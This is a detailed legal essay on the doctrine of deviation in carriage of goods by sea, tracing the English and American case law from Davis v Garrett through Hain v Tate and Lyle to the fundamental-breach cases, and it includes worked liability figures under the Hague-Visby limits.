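# Deviation in the carriage of goods by sea, and whether its penalty suits AI agents

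## Sea carriage contracts and what counts as a deviation

In the law of sea carriage, a deviation is a ship's voluntary departure from the route the carrier agreed to follow, or from the usual route if the contract named none. Maritime law has treated it as a serious wrong for centuries. *Deviation in contracts of sea carriage* (Hubbard, 1986) quotes a 1614 law of the Hanseatic towns under which a master who sailed "without cause" to the wrong harbour had to pay for any loss himself. English courts went further. On the strict reading of the House of Lords' 1936 decision in *Hain Steamship v Tate and Lyle*, a carrier that deviates without justification can lose every contract term that protects it, even if the detour did no harm. The severity of that penalty depends on what those terms are worth, which in turn depends on how a contract of sea carriage works.

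### One cargo from loading to delivery

In 2010 the tanker *Polar* loaded 69,493 tonnes of fuel oil at St Petersburg for carriage to Singapore. The voyage led to litigation, and most of the subject's vocabulary appears in the case, *Herculito Maritime Ltd and others v Gunvor International BV and others* (on the National Archives' site).

The shipowner was the carrier, the party that promises to carry the goods. A charterer can also be the carrier if it makes that promise. A charterer had hired the *Polar* for this one voyage under a charterparty, a contract to hire a ship. The parties had agreed the freight, which is the price of the carriage, on the basis that the ship would go by Suez.

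The shipper, a company in the Rosneft group, received six bills of lading for the oil. A bill of lading is a receipt for the goods and a record of the terms of carriage. Traders can also transfer it, and whoever lawfully holds it can claim the cargo at the destination. These six made the oil deliverable to the order of a bank. Gunvor, a trading company, was their lawful holder and eventually received the whole cargo in Singapore, so it counts as the cargo owner here.

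In between, Somali pirates seized the ship in the Gulf of Aden, held her for about ten months and released her for a ransom of $7.7 million. The ransom saved both the ship and her cargo of oil. Under an old rule of maritime law called general average, when someone makes a sacrifice or pays an expense to save the whole venture, everyone with property in it shares the cost in proportion to the value saved. For example, if a ship worth $20 million and a cargo worth $40 million (round figures, not the *Polar*'s) were saved by a ransom of $6 million, the ship's share would be $2 million and the cargo's $4 million. The carrier may keep the cargo until it has security for the cargo's share, usually a guarantee from the cargo's insurers. In the *Polar*'s case the cargo side disputed that it owed anything, and the UK Supreme Court decided for the shipowner in January 2024.

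### What the carrier owes for damaged goods

If the oil had arrived spoiled, other rules would have decided who paid. The most basic is the liability of a common carrier, one that offers to carry for anyone who will pay. Without a special contract, such a carrier is liable for loss or damage even if it was not at fault. It is excused if the cause was an act of God, the sovereign's enemies, the nature of the goods or the shipper's own fault, and in few other cases. The common law also put the carrier under an absolute duty to provide a seaworthy ship. Lord Hamblen (2021) observed in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* that the terms of the contract now invariably govern that duty, and that the main conventions reduce it to a duty of due diligence.

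Few shipowners would choose to trade on the bottom layer alone, so their contracts list causes of loss for which the carrier will not pay. By the late nineteenth century these lists of exceptions had grown so long that legislatures stepped in. According to *The Dossier* (2023) of the Comité Maritime International (CMI), a private body that works for uniform maritime law, the United States acted first, with the Harter Act of 1893. New Zealand, Australia and Canada followed. The CMI then drafted what became the Hague Rules of 1924, which are best read as a bargain. The carrier gets a fixed list of exceptions, a cap on what it pays (the package limit) and a short time limit for claims. In return, it cannot contract out of its basic duties to the ship and the cargo. Brick Court Chambers' *Negligence, Incompetence, Deviation and Unseaworthiness* notes that the bargain covers essentially the period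 from loading to discharge.

In *The Aqasia* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that the original Hague limit of £100 "per package or unit", which a charterparty had incorporated, did not apply to bulk cargo. The arithmetic is therefore easier to show with crates than with bulk oil. In an invented example, a ship carries 20 crates of machine parts, each weighing 500 kg and worth $10,000 on arrival. Seawater gets into the hold and ruins them all, causing a loss of $200,000.

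Under common carrier liability alone, the cargo owner would recover the full $200,000 by showing that the crates were sound when loaded and ruined when unloaded.

The Hague-Visby Rules, the amended version of the Hague Rules that the UK uses, also contain exceptions to the carrier's liability. The most surprising excuses the carrier for the negligence of its own master and crew in navigating or managing the ship. If the water came in because the officer of the watch ran the ship onto a charted rock, the cargo owner recovers nothing, and this exception saves the carrier $200,000.

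Suppose instead that the carrier sent the ship to sea with a rotten hatch cover that any competent inspection would have found. The carrier then has no exception to rely on, but the package limit still caps what it owes. Under *The Hague Rules as amended by the Brussels Protocol 1968*, the carrier pays at most 666.67 units of account per package or 2 units per kilogramme, whichever is higher, unless the shipper declared the nature and value of the goods before shipment and the bill of lading records them. The unit is the special drawing right (SDR) of the International Monetary Fund, worth about $1.44 on a conversion that MarineLink printed in June 2026. For a 500 kg crate, the limit by weight is higher, at 1,000 SDR. The limit for twenty crates is therefore 20,000 SDR, or $28,800, which is $171,200 less than the claim and about a seventh of it.

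Finally, the same rules require the cargo owner to sue within one year of delivery, or of the date when the carrier should have delivered. If it sues in the thirteenth month, it cannot recover the remaining $28,800 either.

Real disputes follow the same pattern, with larger sums. In *Yemgas v Superior Pescadores*, which Mr Justice Males decided in 2014, machinery bound for a gas plant in Yemen shifted in the hold as the ship crossed the Bay of Biscay. The cargo side put its losses at more than $3.6 million before any package limit. The carrier admitted liability up to the Hague-Visby limit. According to CMI, the parties then fought as far as the Court of Appeal over a further $200,000, which the cargo side said was due under the older Hague limit. That limit, set at £100 in 1924, could exceed its replacement probably because the Hague Rules take their pounds at gold value, and a hundred gold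 pounds are worth many times a hundred paper ones. The cargo side lost because the Court of Appeal read the contract as adopting the newer rules.

### Which rules are in force in 2026

The Yemgas argument was possible because several generations of rules coexist. The table shows the status of each set of rules and the most the owner of the 20 crates could recover under its package limit.

| Rules | Standing in October 2026 | Limit (the higher figure applies) | Cap on the crate claim |
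|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Rules 1924 | In force since 1931 | £100 per package or unit | £2,000 at face value, far more in gold |
| Hague-Visby Rules (1924 text with Protocols of 1968 and 1979) | In force since 1977 | 666.67 SDR per package or 2 SDR per kg | $28,800 |
| Hamburg Rules 1978 | In force since 1992, 36 parties | 835 SDR per package or 2.5 SDR per kg | $36,000 |
| Rotterdam Rules 2008 | Not in force, 5 parties of the 20 needed | 875 SDR per package or 3 SDR per kg | $43,200 |
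| US Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1936 | In force, the American enactment of the Hague Rules | $500 per package | $10,000 |

The party counts for the two later conventions come from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. Ecuador is the newest party to the Hamburg Rules, with effect from 1 August 2026. The five parties to the Rotterdam Rules are Spain, Togo, Congo, Cameroon and Benin. The United States signed the Rotterdam Rules in 2009 but has not ratified them, according to UNCITRAL's list.

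Treaty membership is only a rough guide to which rules govern a cargo, because countries also pass their own laws. Canada belongs to neither the Hague nor the Hague-Visby convention, yet Courthouse Libraries BC's *Hague-Visby Rules* cites a 2001 Canadian statute that gives the Hague-Visby text the force of law. Australia and China have hybrid regimes that include parts of the Hamburg Rules. CMI cites an Australian judge who in 2022 identified six liability regimes and had to choose among four of them to settle a single package limit. CMI campaigns for the Rotterdam Rules, so it has an interest in making the current system look bad. The English cases on deviation mostly concern the common law, the Hague Rules or Hague-Visby.

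### How the law fixes the route

All of this protection assumes that the carrier is performing the voyage it promised. The contract often names a loading port and a destination but no route, so the law implies a duty about which route to take. That duty comes from *Davis v Garrett* (1830), in which a barge taking lime from the Medway to the Regent's Canal called, for no apparent reason, at two ports in the opposite direction. *Voyage Charters*, a practitioners' text available on i-law, quotes the court's implied duty to proceed "without unnecessary deviation in the usual and customary course". The duty binds both ships that carry for all comers and ships chartered for a single voyage.

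If the charterparty or bill of lading expressly prescribes a route, the ship must follow it. Otherwise the ship must take the usual route between the two ports. If nobody proves what is usual, the court presumes that it is the direct geographical route. Lord Porter set out these rules in *Reardon Smith v Black Sea and Baltic*. The facts of that case show why it matters that the direct route is only a presumption.

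In *Reardon Smith Line, Ltd. v. Black Sea & Baltic General Insurance Company* (1939), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, a ship loaded a full cargo of ore for Baltimore at Poti, at the eastern end of the Black Sea. She left the direct course to the Bosphorus to refuel at Constantza, on the Romanian coast, and stranded there. Part of the ore was jettisoned, and the owners incurred general average expenses. They claimed the cargo's share from its insurers, who had given a guarantee to get the cargo released. The receivers of the jettisoned ore withheld the balance of the freight. Liability for both sums depended on whether the call at Constantza was a deviation.

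The House of Lords held that the ship had kept to her usual route, although on a map the call at Constantza plainly looks like a deviation. It admitted the owners' evidence that vessels of this kind on this trade usually bunkered (took on fuel) there. The owners had a second argument available because the charterparty gave the steamer "liberty to call at any port or ports, in any order" to bunker, according to the 1938 report of the Court of Appeal stage in Lloyd's Law Reports.

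Some accounts put the steps in another order. Ndi and Alawneh (2015), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Ethos, Role and Function of Implied Obligations*, place the direct route second, after the agreed one, and consider custom only where there is more than one geographical route. That cannot be quite right as English law, because there was a usable direct route from Poti to the Bosphorus, and on their order the owners in *Reardon Smith* would have lost.

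Two years later, the US Fourth Circuit considered much the same facts in *The San Giuseppe* (1941), where a ship sailing from the Gulf of Mexico to London had put in at Norfolk, Virginia. The detour was large. On the direct route, she would have been 740 miles offshore when her master received a radio message from the Italian government. But the trial court found, with support from many witnesses, that coal-burning ships on such voyages had long called at Norfolk for fuel. The finding applied only to coal burners, and the evidence in *Reardon Smith* was likewise limited to one type of ship. Two ships leaving the same port for the same destination can therefore have different usual routes because they burn different fuel.

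Custom of this kind has to be an existing practice, not one the carrier makes up after the event. The shipowner had a weaker case in *The Willdomino* (1927), which reached the US Supreme Court. Its lawyers had reportedly told the lower court that the plan was to sail directly from the Azores to New York, but on appeal they insisted that the ship had been heading for North Sydney, Nova Scotia. The Court found an inexcusable departure on either version, and added that nothing in the bills of lading suggested that the vessel might "wander about the sea".

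The same judgment repeats the standard American definition of deviation, a "voluntary departure without necessity, or any reasonable cause, from the regular and usual course". The exception for necessity and reasonable cause covers departures that the law permits, above all those made to save life. The word "voluntary" excludes departures the carrier did not choose. A ship that a gale drives fifty miles off her track has not deviated, since the carrier promised to steer a certain voyage and could not guarantee the weather. An error of navigation is not a deviation either, because the helmsman who lets the ship wander off the line is still attempting the agreed voyage.

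A voluntary departure need not be blameworthy, though. In *Hain* the master set off for the wrong place only because a telegraph failure had kept his orders from him, but the House of Lords still held that the ship had deviated, because he had chosen that course. Whether a departure was voluntary can greatly change what the carrier owes, even if the ship ends up in the same place. Under Hague-Visby the carrier of the 20 crates pays nothing if careless steering took the ship there, but on the strict view it may owe the whole $200,000 if the master ordered the change of course without justification.

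## The strict view: deviation can cost the carrier the whole contract

English courts took about a century to arrive at this penalty. In *Deviation*, an article in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, Dockray argues that judges reached the modern rule only in stages, which he traces through three decisions from 1830, 1890 and 1936. The judges of 1830 still cared whether the detour had anything to do with the damage, but by 1936 that no longer mattered.

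### How causation dropped out

In the 1830 decision, *Davis v Garrett*, the barge *Safety* was carrying about 114 tons of lime when the master made unexplained calls in the wrong direction, which delayed the voyage by twenty-four hours. The barge then met a storm, water got into the lime, and fire destroyed the barge. The bill of lading excused the carrier for fire and the dangers of the seas. The carrier also argued that the detour was too remote from the loss, since the barge might have met a storm even on the proper route.

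Hubbard reports that the court first answered that a master would hardly ever be liable for a deviation if that defence worked. Chief Justice Tindal then gave what he called the real answer, that no wrongdoer may "apportion or qualify his own wrong". The loss had happened while the wrongful act was in operation, and a bare possibility that it would have happened anyway was no defence.

Tindal added a proviso to that line, though lawyers often quote it as if it were the whole rule. He said the result might be different if the carrier could show that the same loss "must have happened" without the detour. So *Davis* is still a rule about causation, with a heavy burden of proof on the carrier. An American court read it that way in *Collier v. Valentine*, where a steamboat had sunk. Relying on Tindal's proviso, the court allowed her owners to try to prove that she would have sunk even if she had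 been seaworthy. A carrier in default could escape liability by proving that the loss was independent of the default, but not if the default might have contributed to it.

In 1890 Lord Esher put the rule differently in *Balian v Joly, Victoria & Co*. He said that a shipowner whose master left the agreed voyage lost the benefit of every clause that reduced what he had to pay. As he worded it, the rule did not depend on what caused the loss. Dockray calls the judgment puzzling and treats it as the trigger for what followed.

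In *Thorley v Orchis* (1907), a ship bound from Limassol to London called at two extra ports in Asia Minor. The cargo was damaged only during unloading in London, and the bill of lading contained an exception for that kind of damage. On Tindal's approach, the carrier had a respectable argument that the exception applied, because the detour was over and had no evident connection with the bad unloading. The Court of Appeal held that no connection was necessary for the carrier to lose the exception. Collins MR reasoned that the undertaking not to deviate is a condition of the contract, which the carrier must perform before it can rely on the contract at all.

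Tindal had asked whether the carrier could show that the detour made no difference to the loss. Under Collins's approach, causation no longer mattered, because a carrier that made a detour had not earned the right to rely on its contract.

Suppose the ship carrying the 20 crates from the earlier example makes an unjustified one-day call, rejoins its route and reaches port with the crates intact. The stevedores then drop and ruin all of them, and the contract excuses the carrier for stevedores' negligence. Under *Davis*, the carrier pays nothing if it can prove that the stevedores would have dropped the crates anyway. Under *Thorley*, it pays the full $200,000, because none of the common carrier's few defences covers a dropped crate.

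The judges in *Thorley* agreed on the result but gave different reasons, which Karagiannis (2000) compares in *The Doctrines of Deviation and Fundamental Breach*, a master's dissertation at the University of Cape Town. Collins held that the deviation ended the whole contract. Cozens-Hardy LJ held, more narrowly, that the parties had meant the exceptions to protect the carrier only if it sailed the agreed voyage. If the whole contract ends, so does the cargo owner's promise to pay freight, yet the court remarked in passing that the cargo owner would still have to pay. Karagiannis suggests that the judges may have been reluctant to let a carrier go unpaid for a cargo it had delivered.

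Two later cases clarified what a carrier keeps after deviating. In *Internationale Guano v MacAndrew* (1909), part of the damage came from the nature of the cargo, and some of it had occurred before the ship deviated. The shipowner argued that the exception in its charterparty should at least cover that part. The court refused because the entire contract no longer applied, even to damage done before the deviation. But the shipowner still had a common carrier's defence for damage caused by the nature of the goods, so it could escape that part of the claim if it proved that the spoilage would have happened without the detour.

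In *James Morrison v Shaw Savill* (1916), the King's enemies caused the loss after the ship had called at a port that the bill of lading did not allow. The carrier could not use the contract's exception for King's enemies. It could use the common carrier's defence of the same name only by proving that the enemy would have caused the loss even without the detour. Tindal's proviso therefore survived only for a handful of common-law defences and no longer helped a carrier that relied on its contract. Hubbard thinks that even those defences are unavailable when the loss happens during the detour or because of it, which is harder to reconcile with *Morrison* as Karagiannis describes it.

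The carrier cannot rely on the Hague Rules either. According to Karagiannis, the House of Lords held in *Stag Line v Foscolo Mango* (1931) that the statutory exceptions do not protect a carrier on a voyage that the contract does not cover. Many courts in both common-law and civil-law countries have also denied a deviating carrier the package limit, according to Hubbard, who doubts that they were right.

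### The voyage of the *Tregenna*

In July 1930 Farr & Company, sugar dealers in New York, chartered the steamship *Tregenna* from the Hain Steamship Company. The ship was to load at least 7,030 tons of bagged sugar, first in Cuba and then at a port on the south coast of San Domingo, and take it to Europe. The fullest account of what happened next is in the judgment of Conger, the New York district judge who tried the American half of the dispute in 1940.

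On 17 July the shipowner's brokers cabled the master, care of agents at Casilda in Cuba, that his second port was to be Santiago and his third San Pedro de Macoris. Casilda had no telegraph office, so the telegraph agent in nearby Trinidad gave the message to a chauffeur who was driving to Casilda. It never reached the ship. The brokers had asked for an acknowledgement but did not follow up when none came.

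The master instead received the order for Santiago through a letter to the agents at Casilda, and he sailed for Santiago on 24 July with 1,867 tons. Two days later he received a copy of the charterparty, which showed that he was to load at a Dominican port as well. He loaded another 3,123 tons at Santiago, bringing the total to 4,990 tons, 2,040 short of the minimum. He asked the local agents whether they were sure that Santiago was the last loading port. He also wrote on the bills of lading that dead freight (payment for space that a charterer promised to fill but left empty) was due. On 29 July he sailed for Queenstown, Ireland, via Norfolk, Virginia, where he was to take on coal.

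At about noon the next day, some 28 hours out, the Santiago agents told him by wireless to go to San Pedro. He turned back at once. From there the ship had to pass along the north side of the island instead of the south, and the mistake added 265 miles to the passage from Santiago.

At San Pedro the ship loaded about 2,789 tons for a company to which Farr had sublet the space. She left without a pilot at 5:34 p.m. on 6 August, and by 5:50 she was hard aground, still inside the harbour entrance. The crew had to land the entire cargo, some of it damaged, and the owners hired another ship, the *Baron Dalmeny*, to carry the undamaged sugar onward. The stranding also caused general average expenses.

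The ship was due to call at San Pedro under the contract, and she was back on the agreed voyage by the time she stranded. At ten knots, 265 miles takes a little over a day, so the detour may have changed the light and the tide in which she left harbour. It is hard to find any closer link between the detour and the stranding.

### Five rulings on one voyage

Two lawsuits followed. Tate and Lyle, the sugar refiners, had bought the Cuban sugar and held its bills of lading. They had paid a deposit towards general average to get the sugar released, and they sued in England to recover the deposit. The shipowner counterclaimed for a contribution and the balance of the freight. Mr Justice Roche tried the case, *Tate & Lyle, Ltd. v. Hain Steamship Co., Ltd* (1933), which went to the Court of Appeal in 1934 and the House of Lords in 1936. In New York, Farr claimed for the damaged sugar and the shipowner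 claimed freight. Judge Conger decided for Farr, but the Second Circuit reversed him the following year in *Farr v. Hain SS Co*, in a judgment by Hand (1941).

| Ruling | Deviation? | Waived? | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche J, 1933 | No, because the charterer's failure to get the order to the master excused it | Did not arise | Tate and Lyle, whose claim depended on a deviation |
| Court of Appeal, 1934 | Yes | No | The shipowner, which also lost the balance of the freight |
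| House of Lords, 1936 | Yes | By the charterer, but not by Tate and Lyle | Tate and Lyle for general average, under their bond only; the shipowner for the balance of the freight under the bills |
| New York district court, 1940 | Yes | No | The shipowner, up to its statutory limit of liability |
| Second Circuit, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Farr, which also owed freight |

"Loss" in the English rows means the general average contribution, and in the American rows it means the damage to the sugar.

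Only Roche J thought that the ship had not deviated, because he put the duty of getting the order through on the charterer. Lord Justice Scrutton disagreed in the Court of Appeal, in a passage that Conger quotes. He said that a charterer that gives its order to the shipowner's agent has nothing more to do, and that if the agent fails to pass it on, the shipowner has no excuse. Scrutton also criticised the master, who had the charterparty at Santiago but "either did not read it or did not understand it". Hand agreed that a master about to cross the Atlantic with five-sevenths of a cargo should at least have tried to find out why.

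Waiver was the harder question. A party waives a breach when it knows of it and chooses to keep the contract in force, and the courts disagreed about whether Farr had made that choice. Hubbard writes that the charterer itself contacted the master once the error came to light. If so, waiver would be easy to find. Conger found, however, that Farr told nobody to recall the ship. Farr learned that the ship was at San Pedro a few hours after she began loading, and let her finish without protest. Hand thought this silence alone was enough to waive the breach, as the House of Lords had.

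The charterer's waiver did not bind Tate and Lyle, because they were claiming under bills of lading that someone else had transferred to them, not under the charterparty. Scrutton thought an 1888 case, *Leduc v Ward*, had already rejected the idea that a charterer's conduct could waive a deviation on behalf of later holders of the bill. The rule makes commercial sense because a buyer pays for the document relying on what is written in it, and cannot see what the charterer and the shipowner have since said to each other, or failed to say. If a charterer's silence at San Pedro could reduce a refiner's rights in England, bills of lading would be worth less to buyers.

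The House of Lords agreed with Tate and Lyle that, as holders of the bills of lading, they owed neither general average nor the balance of the freight. But they had also signed a Lloyd's average bond, a standard form in which the receiver of a cargo promises to pay its share of the general average loss so that the shipowner will release the goods. The Lords held them liable on the bond because it was a separate contract, made after the stranding, and did not end with the bills. Farr's waiver probably helped the shipowner, because it kept the charterparty in force and so left a contribution for the bond to secure.

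The carrier therefore lost rather little in the leading case for the strict rule. It lost its freight claim under the bills, although the Lords left open whether it could recover a reasonable sum for the carriage instead. It kept the right to a general average contribution, and in New York it eventually avoided paying for the sugar.

### Lord Atkin's election

*Hain* was important because Lord Atkin explained why a deviation has the effect it does. According to Hubbard, the earlier cases had left open whether a deviation ends the contract automatically or destroys only its exceptions.

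Lord Atkin rejected both. If a deviation ended the contract automatically, a shipowner who regretted the bargain could get out of it by deviating. He also saw no reason to single out the exceptions, since courts had refused to let a deviating shipowner enforce demurrage too, the charge for keeping a ship too long in port.

His own theory was that a deviation is an ordinary breach of contract, but one so serious that, "however slight the deviation", the cargo owner may treat it as going to the root of the contract and declare itself no longer bound by any term. If the cargo owner ends the contract, the carrier loses all its protections and the cargo owner no longer has to pay freight. If the cargo owner knows of the deviation and keeps the contract, every term still applies, including the exceptions that protect the carrier. This choice is called election, and the cargo owner cannot reverse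 it later, even if the other option turns out to be more profitable.

Karagiannis points out that under general contract law a contract ends when the innocent party chooses to end it, not at the time of the breach. In *Hain*, however, that choice, or election, takes effect from the start of the deviation, and the strict rule could not work otherwise. The *Tregenna* left her route on 29 July and stranded on 6 August, and a receiver in England would hear about the detour only later. If the receiver's election took effect on the day it was made, the exceptions would still have been in force when the ship hit the rock and would have covered the stranding. Karagiannis calls the election fictitious, since a cargo owner cannot in practice end a contract while its goods are still at sea. The criticism is fair up to a point, but a rule that required prompt notice from people who had no means of knowing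 about the deviation would be useless to most cargo owners.

On Hand's account of election, a cargo owner that learns of the deviation only after the goods have arrived, and then accepts them, gives up none of its rights. If it learns during the voyage and says nothing, it cannot later claim that the rest of the voyage took place outside the contract, because the shipowner will naturally have assumed that the contract still applied. Hand compared this to a building owner who discovers a breach, lets the builder carry on, and later announces that the contract had been over all along. Even a cargo owner that stayed silent probably keeps an ordinary claim for harm the detour caused, such as delay. Hand found no decision on this point and assumed it by analogy with cases on late delivery.

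Conger had read the American cases differently. On his view, a shipper that discovered a deviation could cancel the contract and treat the goods as converted, meaning that the carrier had in law taken them for itself. Or it could accept the goods and still hold the carrier liable for all later damage, even damage unrelated to the detour. The second option would let the shipper affirm the contract while denying the carrier the contract's exceptions to liability. Under Lord Atkin's theory, a shipper cannot do both, and Hand could find no evidence that American law differed from English law on the point. Hand said that nothing in the cases Conger had relied on suggested that the shipper knew of the deviation before the goods arrived or were lost.

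Because Hand found that Farr had waived the deviation, the charterparty remained in force, including its exception for stranding. That exception excused the shipowner even if the master's negligence caused the stranding, so Farr's claim failed. Conger had awarded Farr damages for the same stranding. He and Hand differed only on the legal effect of Farr's silence while the ship loaded at San Pedro.

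Other judges later built a general doctrine on *Hain*. The House of Lords finally discarded that doctrine in *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980) but, as Dockray notes, did not overrule *Hain* itself.

### The American insurer cases and a Canadian puzzle

American courts say that an unjustified deviation turns the carrier into an insurer of the cargo, a position that Hand equated with a common carrier's. The leading authority is *The Willdomino*, in which the ship left the Azores ostensibly for New York but went to Nova Scotia.

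In *Steamship Willdomino v. Citro Chemical Company* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held a ship that had deviated liable as an insurer for "any damage suffered by the cargo". The Court noted that she had set out on a passage of 2,290 miles with 629 tons of coal, which her officers knew to be grossly inadequate. After heading towards New York for five or six days, she changed course for North Sydney and arrived with 62 tons left. Between North Sydney and Halifax, the crew's negligent navigation put her on a reef or another submerged object, and seawater ruined 503 casks of citrate of lime. The owners pleaded an emergency, but the Court replied that an emergency which excuses a departure cannot come from "circumstances deliberately planned" or from gross negligence.

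Those words are as broad as anything in *Thorley*, but the court did not need them to decide the case. The ship hit that reef because it had gone to Nova Scotia, so a court applying Tindal's test would very likely have reached the same result. The case is therefore weaker authority for ignoring causation than its language suggests.

A year later, in the *Malcolm Baxter, Jr.*, the US Supreme Court limited the rule to voluntary deviations. If the master leaves the route by choice, the carrier becomes an insurer, liable even for damage the deviation did not cause. But if the ship leaves its route because it was unseaworthy, the carrier loses its contract terms only to the extent that the unseaworthiness caused the damage.

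Courts have also disagreed about how much a carrier must pay once it is treated as an insurer. In *Calderon v. Atlas Steamship Co* the carrier had taken the goods past their port, and a peril of the sea later destroyed them. A lower federal court treated the overcarriage as a deviation and the carrier as an insurer, but still upheld a clause that limited its liability to $100 a package. The US Supreme Court awarded the full value, according to a Second Circuit passage that Conger quotes. Whether a deviating carrier keeps its liability limit is therefore a separate question from whether it keeps its exceptions, and the lower court took away only the exceptions. Some judges went further and said that a carrier that deviates converts the cargo, but Hand said he would hesitate to go that far.

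*Drew Brown v The Orient Trader* reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 1973. The ship was carrying 1,120 slabs of tin from Penang to Hamilton, Ontario, but her agents began to unload them at Toronto, intending to send them on by road. A fire broke out, and rubber that someone had used to prop up a loose hatch beam melted over the tin. The carrier relied on exemptions for fire in its bills of lading and in an American statute, and also claimed a general average contribution. The cargo owner argued that the switch to road transport was a deviation and that the carrier had therefore lost all of these rights. The trial judge decided for the carrier.

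The CML CMI Database, an online collection of maritime case summaries, gives two incompatible accounts of the appeal in *Drew Brown*. In the first, a 3–2 majority found an unreasonable deviation but no causal link between it and the fire, so the carrier kept its exemptions and its contribution. In the second, the court held that the deviation had ended the contract, ordered the carrier to pay $21,686.78 and rejected its claim for a contribution. The first account, which names the majority, is more likely to be right, and the second reads like the reasoning of the two dissenting judges, Hall and Spence. If so, the Canadian majority restored the causal test that *Thorley* had removed, in a case where the bills of lading specified American law. But the summary is too confused to justify citing *Drew Brown* for either proposition without checking the judgment.

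### The case for the strict rule

Supporters of the strict rule start from what the parties agreed, so they need not show that the detour put the *Tregenna* on the rock. A cargo owner accepts a long list of exceptions in return for carriage on a particular voyage, with particular seas and ports and a rough duration. A carrier that sails a different voyage is claiming the benefit of a bargain it has not performed. Fletcher Moulton LJ wrote in *Thorley*, in a passage that the CML CMI Database quotes, that a deviation alters the voyage "so essentially" that the terms written for the carrier's benefit no longer protect it. Scrutton spoke of a joint adventure that the carrier has abandoned.

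Judges had long applied a similar rule in bailment, the law on holding other people's goods, and Dockray traces the deviation doctrine partly to it. Someone who holds goods for a stated purpose and uses them for another becomes liable for whatever happens to them. Suppose a man borrows a van to move a sofa across town, on the understanding that he need not pay for scratches, and drives it to the coast for the weekend. Few people would say that the understanding covers a scratch at the coast, and the owner should not have to prove that the van would have stayed unscratched in town.

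The comparison works less well if the scratch happens on Monday, while the borrower is moving the sofa. *Thorley* is that kind of case. A defender of the rule has to say that a voyage is a single thing, and that a ship cannot rejoin it after leaving. On this view, the ship arrives later than it would have, after running risks that nobody accepted, and completes a different voyage from the one the parties agreed to.

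Insurance provides a practical reason for the strict view. A cargo owner usually insures the cargo for a stated voyage, and English law discharges the insurer if the ship deviates from that voyage without lawful excuse, even if the detour was harmless. Steamship Mutual, a shipowners' liability insurer, quotes the statute as ending the cover "as from the time of the deviation". In *Maryland Insurance Company v. Le Roy, Bayard & McEvers* (1812), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the insurers were released because the insured ship had taken on extra cargo that the policy did not allow. The Court treated the consequences of the breach as immaterial.

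A cargo owner who did everything a prudent trader should do could then recover nothing from either the insurer or the carrier. Say that the 20 crates are insured for $200,000 and the master, without the owner's knowledge, makes an unjustified call at a port. A week later, when the ship is back on the usual route, the officer of the watch runs it onto a charted rock. The insurer is not liable because of the call, and the carrier would not be liable either, because its contract excuses negligent navigation.

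Under the strict rule, the carrier pays the $200,000 in the insurer's place because its deviation ended the insurance. Mills, in an article on the history of the rule, identifies this as its original rationale, and Lord Atkin mentioned lost cover in *Hain* as a possible justification. This rationale explains why the rule ignores causation and the size of the detour, the two features that look most unfair, since the insurer was entitled to ignore them too.

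A court had already seen a gap in this reasoning in *Collier v. Valentine*. The cargo owner argued that the carrier must be liable in the insurer's place because an unseaworthy boat would have defeated any policy on the cargo. The judge answered that this would be a better argument in an action for the loss of the policy, but the cargo owner had sued for the loss of the goods. Likewise, if the harm in a deviation case is lost insurance, a court could award the value of that insurance to those who lost it and leave the exceptions in place against cargo owners who lost none.

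The third argument concerns proof and goes back to the court's first answer in *Davis*. After a detour, a ship is never again quite where she would have been at the same hour. Had the *Tregenna* gone straight from Santiago to San Pedro, she would probably have left harbour about a day earlier, in different light and perhaps at a different state of the tide. According to Hand, the rock or shoal she struck was no better marked on the new charts than on the old ones. Only the master and his officers, who work for the carrier, have useful evidence about whether a ship would have escaped an accident without the detour. The cargo owner was not on board and would usually lose a dispute over that question for want of witnesses. Under the strict rule, the owner avoids the dispute because the answer does not affect the carrier's liability.

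That is a good reason to make the carrier prove that the detour was harmless, as Tindal did. It gives less support to *Thorley*, which went further, since the carrier there could have proved everything Tindal required and still lost.

The arguments are also stronger for some detours than for others. A ship that goes a thousand miles out of her way through a war zone really has sailed another voyage, and a shipper might well want nothing more to do with the contract. An afternoon's unauthorised call in a calm port is much less serious, yet *Hain* gives the cargo owner the same right in both cases. Hand could see why the courts treated deviation so severely in extreme cases, but thought it "not entirely apparent why it should always be". He applied the settled rule, though he doubted whether judges would choose it "if the law were to be formulated today for the first time". They might well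 let one party abandon the whole contract only when the other's breach goes to the root of the venture, as they do with other contracts.

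## The opposing view: deviation is an ordinary breach

Hand suggested treating deviation like other breaches of contract. In the 1950s English judges instead extended the deviation rule to contracts that had nothing to do with ships. The House of Lords needed two decisions to stop them, and its reasons are now the main argument against the deviation rule itself.

### Fundamental breach

Many standard forms of the time contained exemption clauses so wide that a business could perform very badly and owe nothing. No general statute controlled such clauses, so judges trying to help customers looked for a rule in the case law. Hubbard quotes Mr Justice Devlin, who cited *Hain* in a 1951 case against the Railway Executive. Devlin said that a party who breaks a fundamental term loses the special terms of the contract unless the other party, knowing all the facts, chooses to keep the contract alive.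 In *Karsales v Wallis* (1956), Lord Denning stated a general principle that a party whose breach goes to the root of the contract cannot rely on its exemption clauses. Lawyers called this the doctrine of fundamental breach.

Hubbard objects that *Hain* is authority for nearly the reverse. Under Lord Atkin's theory, every term stays in force until the cargo owner ends the contract, whereas under Devlin's, exemption clauses disappear at once and return only if the victim affirms the contract. The cargo owner also gives something up under Lord Atkin's theory, because its own promise to pay freight ends with the other terms. Denning's principle in *Karsales* removes only the exemption clause, so the customer loses nothing. Lord Atkin had considered and rejected that reading of the deviation cases.

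The House of Lords first rejected the doctrine in *Suisse Atlantique*, a charterparty case decided in March 1966. Viscount Dilhorne found no rule in the older cases that nullifies an exemption clause after a fundamental breach, and thought that such a rule would restrict freedom of contract. A court should read the clause as part of the whole contract and ask whether the parties meant it to cover what had happened. Lord Reid accepted that this would leave some customers exposed to unfair terms, but thought that Parliament should deal with those terms.

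The Lords did not overrule *Hain*, and at that date they had little choice. Dockray points out that the House did not announce until July 1966, four months later, that it would depart from its own past decisions.

Hubbard finds the speeches in *Suisse Atlantique* unclear, and the Court of Appeal took advantage of this in *Harbutt's "Plasticine" v Wayne Tank* (1970), where the breach had destroyed a factory. It held that *Suisse Atlantique* did not apply, reasoning that the owner of a destroyed factory cannot choose whether to keep the contract going.

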